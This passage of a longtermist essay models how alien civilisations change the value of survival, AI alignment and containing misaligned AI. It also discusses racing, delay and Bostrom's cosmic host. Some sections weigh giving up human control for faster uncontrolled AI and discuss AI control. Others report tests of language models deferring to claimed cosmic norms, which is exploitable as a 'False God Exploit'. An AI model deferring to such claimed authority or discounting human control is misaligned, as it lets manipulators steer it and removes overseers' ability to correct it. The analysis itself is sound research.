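The neighbours in Riché's calculation are fairly good. They recover 84 per cent of the region and *C* is 0.5, so they produce about 0.6 per unit. But if the others were AI-run civilisations that had competed so hard that they spent nearly everything on growth and defence, and almost nothing on anything of value, *C* would fall towards zero, even though they might claim as much of Earth's share as before, or more.

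| Change to one Earth | Good neighbours (*C* = 0.5) | Poor neighbours (*C* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Its civilisation expands when nothing would have, with the usual odds of alignment | +0.17 | +0.67 |
| Its expanding AI is aligned instead of misaligned | +1 | +1 |
| Its misaligned AI stays at home instead of expanding | +0.5 | 0 |

The right-hand column also applies to an Earth with no neighbours, because a region taken by a civilisation with no interest in anything good is worth no more than an empty one. Survival therefore regains all the importance it had lost. After the consistent adjustment for difficulty, survival would be worth three quarters as much as alignment. Someone who expects civilisations like this to take the universe should therefore not follow Riché in giving up most of the case for preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

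Alignment is worth the same in both columns, because it affects only regions that something from Earth will occupy in any case. We can therefore decide that it matters without knowing what the neighbours are like. The values of survival and containment do depend on the neighbours, but a rough average is enough to estimate them because the formula is linear in *C*. If good and poor neighbours are equally likely, *C* is 0.25 on average, so survival is worth 0.42 and containment 0.25.

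All these figures are per unit of Earth's share, because Riché's model sets the value of an aligned civilisation at 1 however much territory it holds. They therefore don't reflect how alignment becomes less important, relative to helping people alive today, when crowding shrinks that share.

The value of zero assigned to a misaligned AI is also an assumption. If such an AI produced a little good, say 0.1, alignment would be worth 0.9 and containment 0.4 if the neighbours were good. If the neighbours were worthless, containment would do harm, because it would replace a little good with none. Containment would also do harm if rival civilisations created vast amounts of suffering. *C* would then be negative, and a misaligned AI that filled the region with harmless machinery would do some good by keeping them out.

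### Control that humans use badly

The value of 1 applies to a civilisation that is aligned in Riché's sense, which human control does not guarantee. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker who took part in Tremlett's symposium, suggested reframing the symposium's main question as a choice between ensuring that humans have final control over AI systems and ensuring that they do good things with that control. MacAskill similarly distinguished making human-controlled futures more likely from making them better.

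The model can include this distinction with one change. Suppose that humans who keep control produce *g* per unit on average, where *g* is between 0 and 1. Replacing a misaligned AI with human control is then worth *g*, whatever the neighbours are like. But human-controlled expansion is better than no expansion only if *g* is greater than *C*. If the neighbours would produce little value, almost any human civilisation meets this condition. If they would produce 0.5, a human civilisation that used its resources at a third of their potential would do more good by not expanding. So when the neighbours are good, how well humans govern matters more than whether they are in control.

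### Whether a misaligned AI is just another alien

Riché would accept alien civilisations taking over the region after an extinction, but not a misaligned AI doing so. In Tremlett's symposium, John asked how these differed, since building a misaligned AI and letting it loose seemed "fairly similar to letting other civilisations take over". Both would leave the region to minds that no human directs, so it is not obvious why we should dread a misaligned AI if we should be nearly indifferent to alien civilisations taking over.

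Riché replied that a misaligned AI does not come from the same distribution as humanity and the aliens, who are like random draws from all the intelligent species that might one day expand. Each species has some chance of aligning its AI with good values, and unless we learn something that sets us apart, we should expect about the same from the aliens as from ourselves. With a misaligned AI, we already know that alignment has failed, so Riché considers releasing one strongly negative.

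A lottery shows why this reply works. Before the draw, a ticket holder has no reason to prefer their own ticket to a stranger's. Once their ticket has lost, any unchecked ticket is worth more. Similarly, in the optimistic scenario an expanding Earth yields 0.67 on average, but one whose AI is known to be misaligned yields nothing.

But the reply depends on not knowing how the aliens' attempts at alignment turned out. If we knew that competition had put escaped AI in charge of every other civilisation, their tickets would have lost too, and John's comparison would be fair. Handing the region to them would then be about as bad as handing it to Earth's failed AI. Releasing such an AI would still be unsafe. Nobody else would put the region to good use, so both survival and alignment on Earth would matter a great deal.

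We can't infer this much from supposing that AI runs the other civilisations, since some founders may have aligned their AI first. Soares and Bensinger guess, without much argument, that only about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If the other two thirds had all created aligned civilisations, the average would be close to Riché's 0.67. Someone who thinks competition has rewarded the ruthless would expect a lower average.

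John had another reason to reject the second hypothesis, that other civilisations would do about as much good per unit as Earth's. He can influence what humans do with the future but not what aliens do. Riché answered that the hypothesis is about the value we should expect from each civilisation, not the difference our efforts can make. Riché is right, but the two disagree less than the exchange suggests, because John's point about influence is a reason to work on alignment, which Riché also recommends.

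MacAskill raised a harder problem, which is what value to assign to alien civilisations. Suppose Earth's civilisation has an expected value of *V*, which a major collective effort could raise or a major collective failure could lower. Assigning *V* to the aliens looks arbitrary, since they might also have made such an effort, or failed to. MacAskill would rather compare our prospects with those of a randomly chosen civilisation, and he thinks we could reasonably conclude that ours are quite a bit better or worse.

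Riché responded that the problem is minor if the differences are below about 1 per cent, but might become serious for people in an unusual position, such as those who choose the values of the first superintelligent AI. This does not answer MacAskill, who was asking about an effort by everyone, though it may be true of what one researcher can achieve.

In the model, the value of survival depends on how well alignment goes. If a successful effort raised *A* from 0.67 to 0.8 while *C* stayed at 0.5, the value of survival would rise from 0.17 to 0.3. If Earth were unusually bad at alignment and *A* were only 0.3, the value would be −0.2, and it would be better on average if nothing from Earth expanded. Riché notes that people who think humanity is especially bad at aligning AI, or has especially worrying values, may get a ratio above 1. Preventing extinction matters less if Earth has good neighbours,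 but progress on alignment would restore some of its importance.

### What to do differently

If the neighbours are good, Riché's first recommendation is to give much less priority to extinction risks that do not come from AI. At a ratio of 0.75, extinction would lose only a quarter of the value of Earth's expansion, so preventing it is worth 75 per cent less. This would matter in practice, because Riché calculates that in 2024 Open Philanthropy, the largest grant-maker in effective altruism, gave 4.0 per cent of its grants to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4 per cent to risks from advanced AI. However, the argument concerns only the very long term. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone would also save billions of living people, whose interest in surviving does not depend on who settles distant galaxies.

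Riché's second recommendation is to aim at *A* rather than at *SA*. The two aims usually favour the same work, but they can conflict over weak, early AI systems. An AI would find it easier to destroy humanity than to also survive afterwards, because to survive it would have to run factories and power stations by itself. An early misaligned AI might therefore kill everyone and then fail, leaving the region to the neighbours. AI control techniques, which aim to keep humans safe even from misaligned AI, could prevent that disaster without making later, stronger AI any better aligned. If a later AI then took over and expanded, the neighbours would lose the region.

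Riché says such work could do more harm than good overall, but considers this pretty unlikely. There is good reason to agree, since people who survived an early disaster would have more time to solve alignment and clear evidence that they needed to. Riché also lists such warning signs among the benefits of AI control, along with getting early AI systems to help with alignment research.

A third proposal is to prepare for failure by making misaligned AI less likely to expand. Developers might train early systems to have an active preference against colonising space, then remove that preference later if the systems proved safe and open to correction. Riché suggests going further and always training towards the values we would want a misaligned AI to have, since developers can change them later if the AI accepts correction.

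This relies on training to instil one value in an AI when training has failed to instil the others. It might work if a dislike of space travel is easier to teach than good values in general, but nobody has shown that it is. It would also have to work on every powerful system, because if ten misaligned AIs shared control of Earth and nine wanted to stay at home, the tenth could still launch the probes.

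How much containment could achieve depends on how often a misaligned AI would fail to expand anyway. Riché puts the chance of such a failure at one half and gives reasons to take it seriously. Developers may train AI systems not to care about survival or long-term influence, and conflicts between AIs may happen so fast that the AIs have no time to think. Fin Moorhouse, who also took part in Tremlett's symposium, finds it hard to imagine AI causing a catastrophe that not even AIs survive. He puts the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1 per cent. MacAskill gives a chance of between 1 and 5 per cent for a slightly different event, a catastrophe this century after which no species capable of advanced technology ever evolves on Earth again.

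If they are right, *S* is close to 1. Few Earths would be left empty, so survival work would gain little, and keeping a misaligned AI from spreading beyond Earth would be very hard. Nearly all the value would then lie in alignment, whatever the neighbouring civilisations were like. Riché accepts that the change of target would then make little practical difference, since work on *SA* would already be work on *A*.

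### Harm to the neighbours

An AI that escaped from Earth would harm aliens as well as waste an opportunity for us, and some ethical views give that harm extra weight. On a person-affecting view, an act is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. MacAskill pointed out in Tremlett's symposium that almost anything we do changes which people will exist on Earth in the far future, so it is hard to say that we benefit any particular one of them. But our actions today do not change which aliens will exist, so those particular aliens would be worse off if our AI took resources that we could have left for them. Someone who cares little about creating future humans could therefore still have a strong reason to keep a misaligned AI from spreading.

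*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* takes this concern further by proposing to send a message into space warning that Earth may soon produce a misaligned AI. It recommends aiming at distant targets first, such as clusters of Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, because nearby aliens have probably noticed us already and those further away would have more time to use the warning. They would have more time because the message travels at the speed of light, faster than the AI's probes. At nine tenths of the speed of light, probes would reach Andromeda, some 2.5 million light years away, about 280,000 years after the message. At 250 million light years, the gap would be about 28 million years.

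If Soares is right about distances, however, there is no one in Andromeda to warn. Any aliens who did receive a warning in time might use it to defend the territory they already held, but most of the loss in Riché's argument occurs in regions that Earth's AI would reach before they did.

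## The view that a share should be claimed early

If space goes to whichever civilisation arrives first, expanding quickly seems to be an advantage in a crowded universe. If humans spend a long time deciding how to expand, or make every probe wait for their approval, other civilisations may take the stars they meant to use. Some people conclude that Earth should expand early and fast, even if that means giving machines more freedom than humans otherwise would. They think a somewhat worse civilisation with a large territory may do more good than an admirable one with a small territory.

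In *To Beat Aliens, We Must Become Aliens*, Hanson argues that humans are far from ready to join the expanding civilisations. Our descendants will probably have to pass through several more ages first, each with big changes in habits, styles of thinking and priorities. The next might be an "age of em", in which computer emulations of human brains do most of the work. Many people would see such changes as a loss of humanity, and Hanson expects that people in some age will try to stop the next one from beginning. He fears a world government partly because it could enforce such a ban. In his Twitter polls, two-to-one majorities thought that the values of foragers and farmers would have led them to prevent the ages that followed, which he considers bad news for the future.

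Hanson's argument is about change more than speed. He wants the people of each age to give way to successors whose values they may dislike, so he is asking people today to give up lasting control over what their descendants care about.

Another argument for haste is that whoever first controls the resources of the solar system may control the rest of the future. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Self-copying machines could mine asteroids and build solar collectors from the material, and the collectors would power more mining. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company could use these resources to turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority, without any military action. That country or company could then also launch most of the probes. People with good values therefore have a reason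 to claim these resources before people with bad values do.

### What would make a share fair

When people say that Earth or humanity should secure its fair share, they could mean a share that is fair to distant civilisations, to other states and firms on Earth, or to AIs. A company that seized all the Sun's energy would treat everyone else on Earth unfairly, but it might leave distant aliens with as much as they would have had anyway.

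The simplest rule for dividing stars between distant civilisations is that each star goes to whoever reaches it first. Civilisations can follow this rule without having met, but it favours those lucky enough to have evolved early. Giving civilisations equal territories would correct for that luck, but early civilisations would have to leave stars unused for millions of years until others reached them.

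Neither rule settles what early arrivals owe to species that have yet to evolve. The philosopher John Locke thought that people could acquire unowned land by working it, provided they left "enough, and as good" for others. A civilisation that used every star would leave nothing for later species, and would usually prevent them from evolving. On a person-affecting view, preventing them wrongs nobody, but anyone who cares about the total good in the universe should still count what they would have achieved. A modest way to respect their claims would be to leave alone any planet that already has simple life. However, if a civilisation merely declines to settle a region, the next arrival can take it. To keep the region free for latecomers, the civilisation would have to hold it, so concern for later civilisations can be a reason to claim territory early.

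First arrival is a much worse rule among states and firms on Earth, because everyone concerned is already here and could take part in the decision. A brief lead in rocketry or AI is also a poor reason for anyone to own the solar system. A fair division might give every person an equal claim, or sell rights to resources and share the proceeds. Forethought suggests requiring multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses space resources, perhaps under a rule that takes effect only once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Under existing law, it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space. The United States takes a very permissive view.

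If AIs have interests that matter morally, it would be unfair to give them no share of the universe's resources. But giving every mind an equal share would not work either, because an AI could copy itself until its copies were entitled to almost everything. Forethought describes a milder kind of takeover, in which an AI that cares somewhat about humans leaves them a flourishing, self-governing Earth and controls the resources outside the solar system. The people living on Earth might lack nothing, but if value grows in proportion to the resources used, nearly all the value of the future would depend on what the AI did elsewhere. Such a division would be easier to call fair if humans had agreed to it while they could still refuse.

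### What a delay costs

Suppose that Earth has neighbours a billion light years away in every direction, and that everyone expands at almost the speed of light. These distances are small compared with the reachable universe, so we can treat space as static. If everyone starts at the same time, Earth's civilisation will meet its neighbours halfway, 500 million light years from Earth.

If Earth starts *T* years late, its neighbours cover *T* light years before it sets out, and the two sides split the remaining distance. The boundary therefore moves *T*/2 light years towards Earth. A delay of 1,000 years moves it 500 light years, a millionth of the radius of Earth's region. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses about three millionths of its volume. Earth would have to start about 3.3 million years late to lose 1 per cent.

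Ord has calculated the corresponding losses if no other civilisations exist, in which case delay matters only because the expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach.

| Delay | Volume lost with neighbours | Volume lost if Earth is alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 parts in a billion | 0.2 parts in a billion |
| 1 million years | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 3% | 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 27% | 2% |

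With crowding, Earth loses about 15 times as large a fraction of its potential territory for each year of delay. But that territory is about 36,000 times smaller than it would be without crowding, so the absolute amount lost each year is about 2,400 times smaller. Crowding therefore slightly strengthens the case for putting speed ahead of caution, but weakens the case for working on faster expansion instead of helping people alive today.

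The delays that people propose for AI are far shorter than any in the table except the first. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI labs more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Even if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2026, and the delay held back every probe by 14 years, Earth would lose only about four parts in 100 million of the volume it could reach. On MacAskill's estimate of 10^22 affectable stars, that is still around 400 trillion stars. But if humans have an even chance of keeping control, and an escaped AI would produce a tenth as much good per unit of volume, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised that chance by one in 40 million.

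Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made a similar comparison for a universe without rivals. He estimated that each second of delay in colonising the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives, or about 10^29 if people could live as computer simulations. He still concluded that utilitarians should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the crowded example above, one more percentage point of human control would be worth a delay of about 5.5 million years. Rivals shorten the acceptable delay, but it remains far longer than any delay people are considering.

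A much better argument for haste is that people alive today will die of old age if medicine doesn't advance quickly enough to save them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that for existing people even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The paper sets aside the effects on future generations, so it does not overturn Bostrom's earlier conclusion. Competition with aliens adds almost nothing to the case for haste, so a person who wants AI soon for the sake of the living should say so.

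### When reaching a stage sooner has lasting value

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives a more general account of what we gain by making progress happen sooner. It plots the value humanity produces at each moment as a curve, so the area under the curve is the total value of humanity's future. Advancing all progress by a year moves the curve one year to the left.

The value of advancing progress depends on what brings humanity to an end. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because its stars burn out, a one-year advance replaces a year at today's level of value with an extra year at the final level. The gain is roughly (*v*_final − *v*_now) × *t*, where *t* is the length of the advance in years, and *v*_final and *v*_now are the value produced per year at the end and now. If humanity will end because of a technology it invents, the advance may also bring the end forward.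 In that case, humanity loses a year at today's level without gaining one at the final level. Ord concludes in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the case for faster progress is weak until we know more about whether it also hastens our end.

Even when an advance is good, its value does not grow with the length of humanity's future. Ord finds that for a species that would otherwise last a million years, a one-year advance is roughly as valuable as raising the chance of surviving near-term dangers by one part in a million. He thinks raising that chance is much more achievable. An enhancement, his term for a change that makes every future year better by some proportion, is worth more the longer the future lasts.

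Competition can turn an advance into an enhancement. If whoever reaches a star first can hold it, an earlier start permanently wins more territory, and everything Earth's civilisation does afterwards happens on a slightly larger scale. In the example above, starting a year earlier makes the whole future better by three parts in a billion. In Ord's framework, an equal proportional increase in the chance of surviving near-term dangers would be worth just as much. The gain depends on when the probes leave, so building superintelligence ten years sooner wins no territory if the first launch still happens on the same date.

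The direct loss from a ten-year pause is about three parts in 100 million, but a 1 per cent chance of the pause becoming permanent would make the expected loss 1 per cent of Earth's territory. This risk is the strongest part of Hanson's argument, although neighbours would eventually use much of what Earth gave up. It is also a reason to choose pauses that expire. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period unless people vote to renew them. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, similarly began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later.

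### A lasting handicap in speed

A civilisation loses far more territory by expanding slowly than by starting late, because the shortfall grows throughout the journey. If Earth's civilisation expands at *k* times the speed of its neighbours, it will have covered *k*/(1 + *k*) of the distance between them when they meet. At half their speed, it gets a third of the way instead of halfway. The radius of its territory is then two thirds of what it would have been at equal speed, and the volume is (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, of what it would have been.

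| Earth's speed, as a share of full speed | Distance to the boundary, as a share of the whole | Volume kept with full-speed neighbours | Volume kept if Earth is alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 0.497 | 98.5% | 97% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 85% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 30% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 0.23 | 10% | 3% |

The last column follows from Ord's result that the distance a craft can ultimately reach is proportional to the speed it maintains. If Earth has neighbours, a given speed handicap loses it a smaller proportion of the territory it could have had, because much of the territory is unavailable to it at any speed. Without neighbours, Earth would lose seven eighths of its territory by travelling at half speed.

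The table also shows when it would be worth giving up human control to go faster. Let *s*₁ be the share that Earth would win under human control and *s*₂ the larger share that a faster, uncontrolled AI would win. Human control produces *s*₁*h* and the AI produces *s*₂*m*, where *h* and *m* are the value each produces per unit. Giving up control therefore produces more value only if *m*/*h* is greater than *s*₁/*s*₂.

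If human control halved the speed of expansion, the AI would have to produce at least 30 per cent as much good per unit as humans to be worth having. If control reduced the speed by a tenth, the AI would have to produce 85 per cent as much, and if control only delayed expansion by 1,000 years, 99.9997 per cent. An AI that produced a tenth as much good as humans would be worth having only if human control reduced the speed by about 70 per cent or more.

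The real threshold is usually higher than 30 per cent, because neighbours would use the territory that a slower Earth failed to reach. Suppose they produce half as much good per unit of territory as humans would. If Earth expands at half speed, it keeps 30 per cent of the territory and its neighbours take the other 70 per cent. Average output per unit is then about 65 per cent of the human level, and the faster AI would have to do better than that. The threshold would fall below 30 per cent only if the neighbours did more harm than good.

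An AI's speed advantage is also limited. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers a civilisation that can convert matter completely into energy. If it uses half its launch material as fuel and half as probes, the probes travel at 87 per cent of the speed of light. If 90 per cent is fuel, they travel at 99.5 per cent. Extra fuel adds less and less speed, and collisions with dust eventually limit how fast any craft can go. A civilisation that settled for 87 per cent against neighbours at 99.5 per cent would keep about four fifths of the volume. Human control would slow expansion much more if humans insisted on travelling in person, but they could send machines instead.

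### What a race can burn

A race can also lower the value of what the winner gets. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models colonists who land at a star, grow a colony and send out "seeds" to found new ones. Nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star, so it goes to whoever lands first. If colonies vary enough in their preferences and make their own decisions, the frontier will eventually consist of descendants of those who did whatever kept them in front.

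Life at this frontier would be wasteful. Each colony grows quickly and uses its resources to launch seeds, but on average only one of those seeds survives to found another colony. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry after the others and build nothing lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

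If Earth's civilisation behaved like this, *h* could fall a long way even if humans had chosen to launch the first seeds. A civilisation at 90 per cent of its neighbours' speed would gain nothing by catching up if that meant burning 15 per cent of everything it held. The neighbours might also speed up in response, which would return the boundary to where it had been and leave both sides with fewer resources.

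Sandberg is more optimistic about waste. A civilisation could send probes directly to distant galaxies, leaving few generations of colonists and little time for selection to change them. Fast travel would use very few resources compared with what the probes could reach. But Sandberg warns that settlers far apart could not enforce rules on one another, so good rules would have to be in place before they separated. Most of the value of the universe's resources may lie in saving them for the far future, and he notes that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. A conflict that gave settlers a reason to use their resources at once would then lose far more value than any boundary with aliens.

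Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the character of the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. This is hard to reconcile with his fear of world government. If nobody coordinates, the fastest colonists may use up what they find. An authority strong enough to restrain them might also be strong enough to forbid expansion altogether. Rules that every settler carried from the start could avoid some of this danger, but good rules would take time to work out, and we would lose very little by waiting.

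### Probes that nobody can call back

An early launch might also lock in bad values. Suppose a probe leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light and its founders discover a mistake ten years later. A radio message would catch up with the probe 1,000 years after launch, when it had covered only a tiny part of its journey. The founders could then correct the mistake if the probe was built to accept corrections. Otherwise, no later craft of the same speed could overtake it, and its descendants might settle millions of galaxies with values that nobody on Earth still held. Over longer distances, the expansion of space would eventually prevent even messages from arriving.

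Waiting can also make the probes faster. Sandberg points out that a later launch arrives first if the time it saves on the journey is longer than the wait. Over 500 million light years, a probe at 91 per cent of the speed of light takes about 6 million years less than one at 90 per cent, so it would be worth waiting up to that long for the faster probe. In the crowded example, a 1,000-year wait would also be worthwhile if it made Earth's civilisation three parts in a million better at using what it reached, and working out what to do with the stars could easily bring a larger improvement than that.

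### The race at home

Distance limits how much territory a faster civilisation can take from a slower one. A neighbour that starts a billion light years away and expands 1 per cent faster than Earth's civilisation takes only about 1.5 per cent of the volume that Earth's would otherwise claim. Two groups that both start from Earth have no such protection from each other. In Sandberg's simplest case, the group with more resources takes everything by sending a slightly faster probe to every target the other group has chosen.

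The weaker group can sometimes win by gathering resources close to home first. Sandberg gives an example in which one group uses 80 per cent of the solar system's resources to reach a destination 200 light years away in 240 years. The other can reach only 55 per cent of the speed of light and would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and then uses their energy to travel faster, it can arrive in 214 years. The stronger group could have done the same, so the example mainly shows how much early control of nearby resources matters.

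Small head starts therefore matter a great deal within the solar system. If self-copying machines double in number every six months, a company that starts two years before its rival will have 16 times as many machines for as long as both keep growing. If both grow until they have used up all the available material, the first company will hold about 94 per cent of it. The same lead over distant aliens would gain Earth six parts in a billion.

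An early claim may therefore decide the outcome against other people, or against an AI about to take control, but make almost no difference against aliens. This gives each party on Earth a reason to race the others, but humanity as a whole has no reason to hurry, because Earth's total territory hardly depends on which party wins. If the likely winner would use the resources badly, the others have good reason to stop it, and they could do so by agreement instead of racing. Forethought suggests requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system and delaying large-scale use of the solar system's own resources. It argues that a country should prefer 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing.

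An agreement to wait would be hard to enforce. A company could pose as an asteroid-mining business while building the machines for a much larger expansion, and a secret lead of a few years might be enough. The agreement would have to include inspections in space, starting before anyone had machines that could copy themselves.

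## The view that dealings with other civilisations matter most

If other civilisations will hold most of the universe, Earth's largest effect may be on what happens in their territory. They might trade with whatever spreads from Earth, fight it or learn from it. Hanson expects humans to influence their neighbours after contact. The small model of the stakes left out these dealings. In its crowded example, the others hold 95 units of resources and produce 47.5 units of value, while the stake in human control of Earth's 5 units is 4.5 units of value. Dealings would matter more than control if good dealings raised the value the others produce by more than about 9.5 per cent compared with bad ones.

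That is a lot to expect from a civilisation with a twentieth of the resources, unless the alternative is war. The view is strongest if Earth can also affect civilisations it will never meet, because a smaller change would then be enough. If we include the 900 units beyond Earth's reach, the others produce 497.5, and a change of 0.9 per cent would be enough.

### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives the most sweeping version of the view. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. It could consist of superintelligent AIs, civilisations that span galaxies, gods, or beings who run our world as a computer simulation. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because it could exist in many ways. If the universe is infinite, for example, it contains infinitely many advanced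 civilisations.

The host might care about places it cannot reach, and could influence them indirectly. If humans care about something in the host's territory, the host can decide how to treat it based on how it predicts humans will act. Members of the host might also share norms. Advanced civilisations might converge on similar values, perhaps because they all take advice from AI, or reach agreements by meeting or by predicting one another's choices. Even enemies can want the same rule, as two countries at war may both wish that someone strong enough would step in and stop them.

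Bostrom thinks we would have prudential reasons to respect such norms, since the host might affect things we care about, and also moral reasons. A passenger who shares a sleeping compartment with people who have all asked for the window to stay open should probably leave it open, even if he could overpower them. The host's norms might also be part of morality itself. Or, if moral truths are independent of anyone's norms, beings who know far more than we do about everything else probably know more about morality too.

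Bostrom concludes that we should build superintelligence to be a good "cosmic citizen", which cooperates with others and contributes to their good while keeping some resources for its own purposes. He also urges humility about what Earth can demand. Civilisations might have an equal say, or a say in proportion to the energy they command, and he thinks we should not insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us.

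Bostrom also suggests that, if the host expects the region to go better with a superintelligence than without one, it may dislike delays that make it less likely that we ever build one. If a developer with a year's lead pauses for six months to check its safety measures, rivals will soon catch up, so the pause is unlikely to become permanent. A worldwide moratorium of the same length is more likely to become permanent, because the agencies that enforce it may grow and opinion may harden against superintelligence. But a host made up of Earth's neighbours might prefer that nothing from Earth expanded, since they could then use the region themselves.

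### From a host to norms that bind us

To get from a large universe to norms that should guide us, Bostrom needs five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

- Advanced minds are rational in some sense that we would recognise.
- At least some advanced civilisations can coordinate over vast distances.
- They have stable preferences about the universe at large.
- Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
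- A superintelligent AI could discover what the preferences are.

If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be 17 per cent.

Rationality is the easiest assumption to grant, because a civilisation that settles distant galaxies must be able to plan. Intelligent aliens in general need not bargain or plan as we do, since evolution fits minds to their surroundings, and octopuses are clever and dextrous without having developed technology. Coordination is harder to assume, because neighbours a billion light years apart would wait two billion years for a reply. They would have to arrive at rules without negotiating, and each could check the other's behaviour only near their border. Some civilisations may also have no preferences about distant regions, or may prefer to hide.

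Even if the preferences exist, they may not be moral norms. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it, we may be wise to obey it, but it has no moral authority.

This view is weakest on whether we can discover what other civilisations want. Bostrom's passenger knows what the others want because they have told him, but nobody has told us. A simulator might want us to provide an interesting history, while neighbouring civilisations might want us to leave the stars alone, so an act that pleased one possible host could offend another. A superintelligent AI would reason about this better than we can, but it might still need evidence from astronomy. Bostrom mentions the sensible response of preserving resources, and the willingness to use them well, until we know more. He adds that the host may also care about what we do now, but we cannot act on that without knowing its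 wishes.

### Tests on language models

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, published in 2026, describes a test of whether written instructions can make language models favour the host's norms. The instructions were a constitution, a document that sets out how an AI should behave. It began as 37 clauses modelled on an early constitution from the AI company Anthropic. Six delegates, each representing an ethical outlook, then proposed amendments to every clause. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists them as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School and a delegate for the cosmic host. A language model merged the amendments twice, producing one constitution for a 10 per cent chance that the host exists and another for a 90 per cent chance.

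The models under test then answered 30 dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths, with or without a constitution to guide them. In each dilemma, one answer put human welfare first, another put reducing suffering first, and a third followed the host's norms. Most models answered the set three times, giving about 90 answers per condition.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms 18 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and 0 to 11 per cent for two of OpenAI's GPT models. The 90 per cent constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35 per cent, and the 10 per cent constitution lowered it to about 3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6's figure rose by only 3 percentage points, or about three answers. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly switched from human welfare to reducing suffering, and GPT-5.1 chose the host's norms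 less often than before.

Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only reasoning about which policies an agent should want similar agents to follow. It moved Gemini further towards the host than the 90 per cent constitution had, by 25 points. This suggests Gemini was responding more to the reasoning than to the cosmic setting. However, this constitution also lacked the 90 per cent version's overriding rule against severe suffering, which had led several models to abandon the host's answer in one dilemma involving trillions of suffering simulated beings. The rule's absence could explain some of Gemini's shift.

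The samples are small, and language models wrote both the dilemmas and the constitutions. The tests also provide little evidence about discoverability, because other models had invented the norms that the answers were supposed to follow. They measure how readily a model defers when told that a host probably exists. Such readiness could be dangerous, because anyone who convinced such an AI that they spoke for the host could direct it. In a related conversation, Gemini called attacks that use an AI's deference to cosmic authority a "False God Exploit".

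### Cooperation without contact

Another version of the view does not depend on norms from a host. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, explain evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents who never interact can still benefit one another. It relies on evidential decision theory or a similar theory. Riché's figure for the recovery fraction also relies on evidential decision theory.

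Suppose two civilisations will never meet or communicate. Each can work on its own aims and gain 10 units by its own standards, or work on something both value, such as preventing suffering, and produce 6 units for each of them. A civilisation causes more good by its own standards if it works on its own aims, whatever the other does, so causal decision theory recommends that. But if the two reason so similarly that they are bound to choose alike, they will get 10 units each by working on their own aims or 12 each by working on the shared project. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends the shared project. If a civilisation's choice settles the other's only with probability *c*, the shared project is better when 6 + 6*c* is greater than 10, which means *c* must be above two thirds.

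In a very large universe, some distant civilisations share our values and others do not, and our choices may tell us something about both groups. The researcher Lukas Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, models a choice between benefiting our own values and benefiting those of a randomly chosen civilisation. The answer depends on two numbers:

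- *f*, the average overlap in values, or how much we care about a benefit to a random civilisation's aims compared with an equal benefit to our own;
- *k*, how strongly our choices correlate with those of civilisations that don't share our values, compared with those that do.

Without correlation, benefiting a random civilisation is worth *f* times as much as benefiting ourselves. Correlation changes this multiple to *f* + (1 − *f*)*k*, because helping others is then evidence that others will help us.

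Finnveden gives a one-third chance that his values will turn out to be simple, for instance a concern for pleasure. If they do, he guesses that a third of the relevant civilisations share them. Otherwise, he expects to value benefits to other civilisations a tenth as much as benefits to his own values. These guesses put *f* at about 0.18. He says he is fairly clueless about *k* and tries one third. Help for a random civilisation is then worth 0.45, about two and a half times what it would be without correlation. He suspects that more careful thought would give a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

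In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) says agents may plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with others. Finnveden's formula shows how much this difference matters.

| Relative correlation, *k* | Worth of helping a random civilisation | Multiplier from correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.6 |
| 1/3 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
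| 1/10 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| 1/100 | 0.19 | 1.05 |

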